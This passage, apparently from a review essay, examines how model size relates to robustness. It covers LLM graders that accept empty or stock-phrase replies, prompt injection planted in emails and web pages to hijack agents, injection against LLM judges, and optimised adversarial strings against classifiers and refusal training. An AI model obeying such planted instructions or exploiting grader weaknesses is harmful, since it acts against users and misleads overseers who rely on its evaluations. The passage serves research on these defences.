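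Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model compares the texts literally, the next two sizes notice only a rough similarity, and the middle sizes compare the answers properly. They suspect that the largest models fail because they are capable enough to solve the question themselves, and then compare the correct answer with their own solution when the task was to compare it with the reply. They sometimes saw Claude do this, but seldom saw other models do it.

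To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so that the grader had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. This fits the explanation, but the 7-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate also fell by between 72% and 100% across the five benchmarks, even though the explanation assumes that model was not solving the questions. On NaturalReasoning, the large model still accepted 50.1% of empty replies without seeing the question, so most of its errors there must have another cause. The explanation also doesn't fit LLaMA3-8B, which accepted 82% of empty replies on AIME, whose problems are far too hard for it to have solved that often.

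Even within the Qwen family, a larger model is not inherently easier to fool, because changing how the graders worked could reverse the order of the two sizes. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote of five verdicts, acceptance on the multi-subject questions fell from 51.4% to 5.3% for the large model but rose from 9.0% to 34.6% for the small one. On GSM8K, the same change raised acceptance for both, to 95.5% and 87.6% respectively.

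Retraining almost eliminated the error. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded replies from earlier work, added 20,000 replies cut off after their first sentence and marked as wrong, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on the combined set. None of the ten test replies was in the added data. Averaged across the benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model then accepted the test replies 0.1% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model accepted them 0.8% of the time.

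Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. An earlier 7-billion-parameter grader, fine-tuned on only the original 160,000 replies, already accepted only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the same model without that training. The additional examples mainly reduced the worst cases, cutting the highest acceptance rate for any reply on any benchmark from 11.5% to 2.9%. The retrained 7-billion-parameter grader also agreed with people more closely than the original did (0.90 against 0.80), so it had not simply learned to reject more replies.

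The phrases probably work as non-robust features, because many correct solutions start with one but anyone can write one without giving a solution. However, all the Qwen and LLaMA graders had been instruction-tuned, so the weakness may not come from pretraining.

### Planted instructions

A model that reads email or web pages for a user may come across text telling it to do something the user never asked for. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The claim that more capable models are easier to hijack goes back to the Inverse Scaling Prize, where one winning task required models to treat a command as part of a text rather than obey it. On the 2024 AgentDojo benchmark, which plants instructions in the material that models handle while using tools such as email, more capable models also tended to be easier to hijack. However, in a 2025 report on a large public competition to make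 AI agents break their rules, Zou and colleagues found little correlation between a model's robustness and its size or capability.

The prize can show that larger models do worse on some tasks, but it is weak evidence of a general trend because its organisers set out to find such tasks. According to *Inverse Scaling*, entrants submitted graphs of results on GPT-3 models of different sizes, and the organisers offered up to $100,000 for the strongest and most important example.

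*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the 11 prize tasks, performance first fell as models grew, then rose again in still larger models. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made every downward trend U-shaped or flat. Gema and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the tasks and found that longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference.

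A hijacking also takes more than obedience, because the model has to carry out the attacker's task:

$$P(\text{hijacked}) = P(\text{obeys}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{obeys})$$

Suppose a small model obeys 60% of planted instructions but completes only 20% of the tasks it attempts, while a large one obeys 30% and completes 90%. Attackers would succeed 12% of the time against the small model and 27% against the large one, even though the large model obeys half as often. AgentDojo suggests that weak models' failure to complete tasks might explain part of its result. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would separate a model's tendency to obey planted instructions from its ability to carry them out.

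Obeying a planted instruction also has a different cause from reading subtle cues. The instruction is explicit, so the model doesn't have to infer anything from spelling or layout. It obeys because it mistakenly treats a document as if it had the user's authority. A model that was better at inferring where a text came from might resist more often, because it could tell that the instruction came from a web page. Better instruction following and better source inference could therefore have opposite effects on hijacking, and we can't measure either effect just by looking at how hijacking rates change with capability.

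Planted instructions can also manipulate automated graders. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on grader security, including one on injected text that makes a grader choose the attacker's reply. The empty replies that fooled Qwen2.5-72B contained no instruction to the grader, so instruction-following can't explain that result.

### Model size and optimised attacks

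The clearest evidence on the effect of model size comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the base models in the same way on tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review was positive, then attacked them by adding to each input a short string chosen at random or by an automated search.

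An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the original input correctly, so weak models' mistakes on unaltered inputs could not make them look easier to attack.

Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, one strong attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate rose between the 124-million and 6.7-billion-parameter models. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. The trend was weaker still in Qwen2.5, which Howe and colleagues attribute partly to its narrower range of sizes and partly to its very large pretraining dataset.

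The results were more consistent for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers tested on refusing harmful requests. Each larger model resisted the attack better than the one before. Howe and colleagues believe this is because larger models learn more efficiently from safety training.

They tested a similar idea directly through adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a classifier and trained it on the inputs that had fooled it. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round took more computation. Large and small models improved in proportion, so adversarial training did not widen the larger models' lead.

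Attackers can also spend more. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training, and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For spam detection with Pythia, the relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales:

$$\log A = s \log D + c, \qquad s < 1$$

When the defender doubles its computation, the attacker must multiply its own by $2^s$, which is less than two, to keep up. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more computation. The factor was below two at every model size, so attackers had the advantage throughout. But the lines for larger models were higher, and if that continues, a large enough model could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. This extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters.

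Robustness to these strings also differs from robustness to ordinary typos. An automated search looks for the worst input it can find, while a user's mistakes are closer to a random sample, so a model could handle almost every message from real users and still have inputs that reliably defeat it. After training on random strings, small models became somewhat harder to defeat with the stronger search, whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, but large models gained less.

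Larger models generalized better from the attack they were trained on to a slightly different one. When the researchers trained Pythia on strings at the end of a message and then placed the strings a little earlier, the large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the strings came at the start of the message, no model size gave reliable protection.
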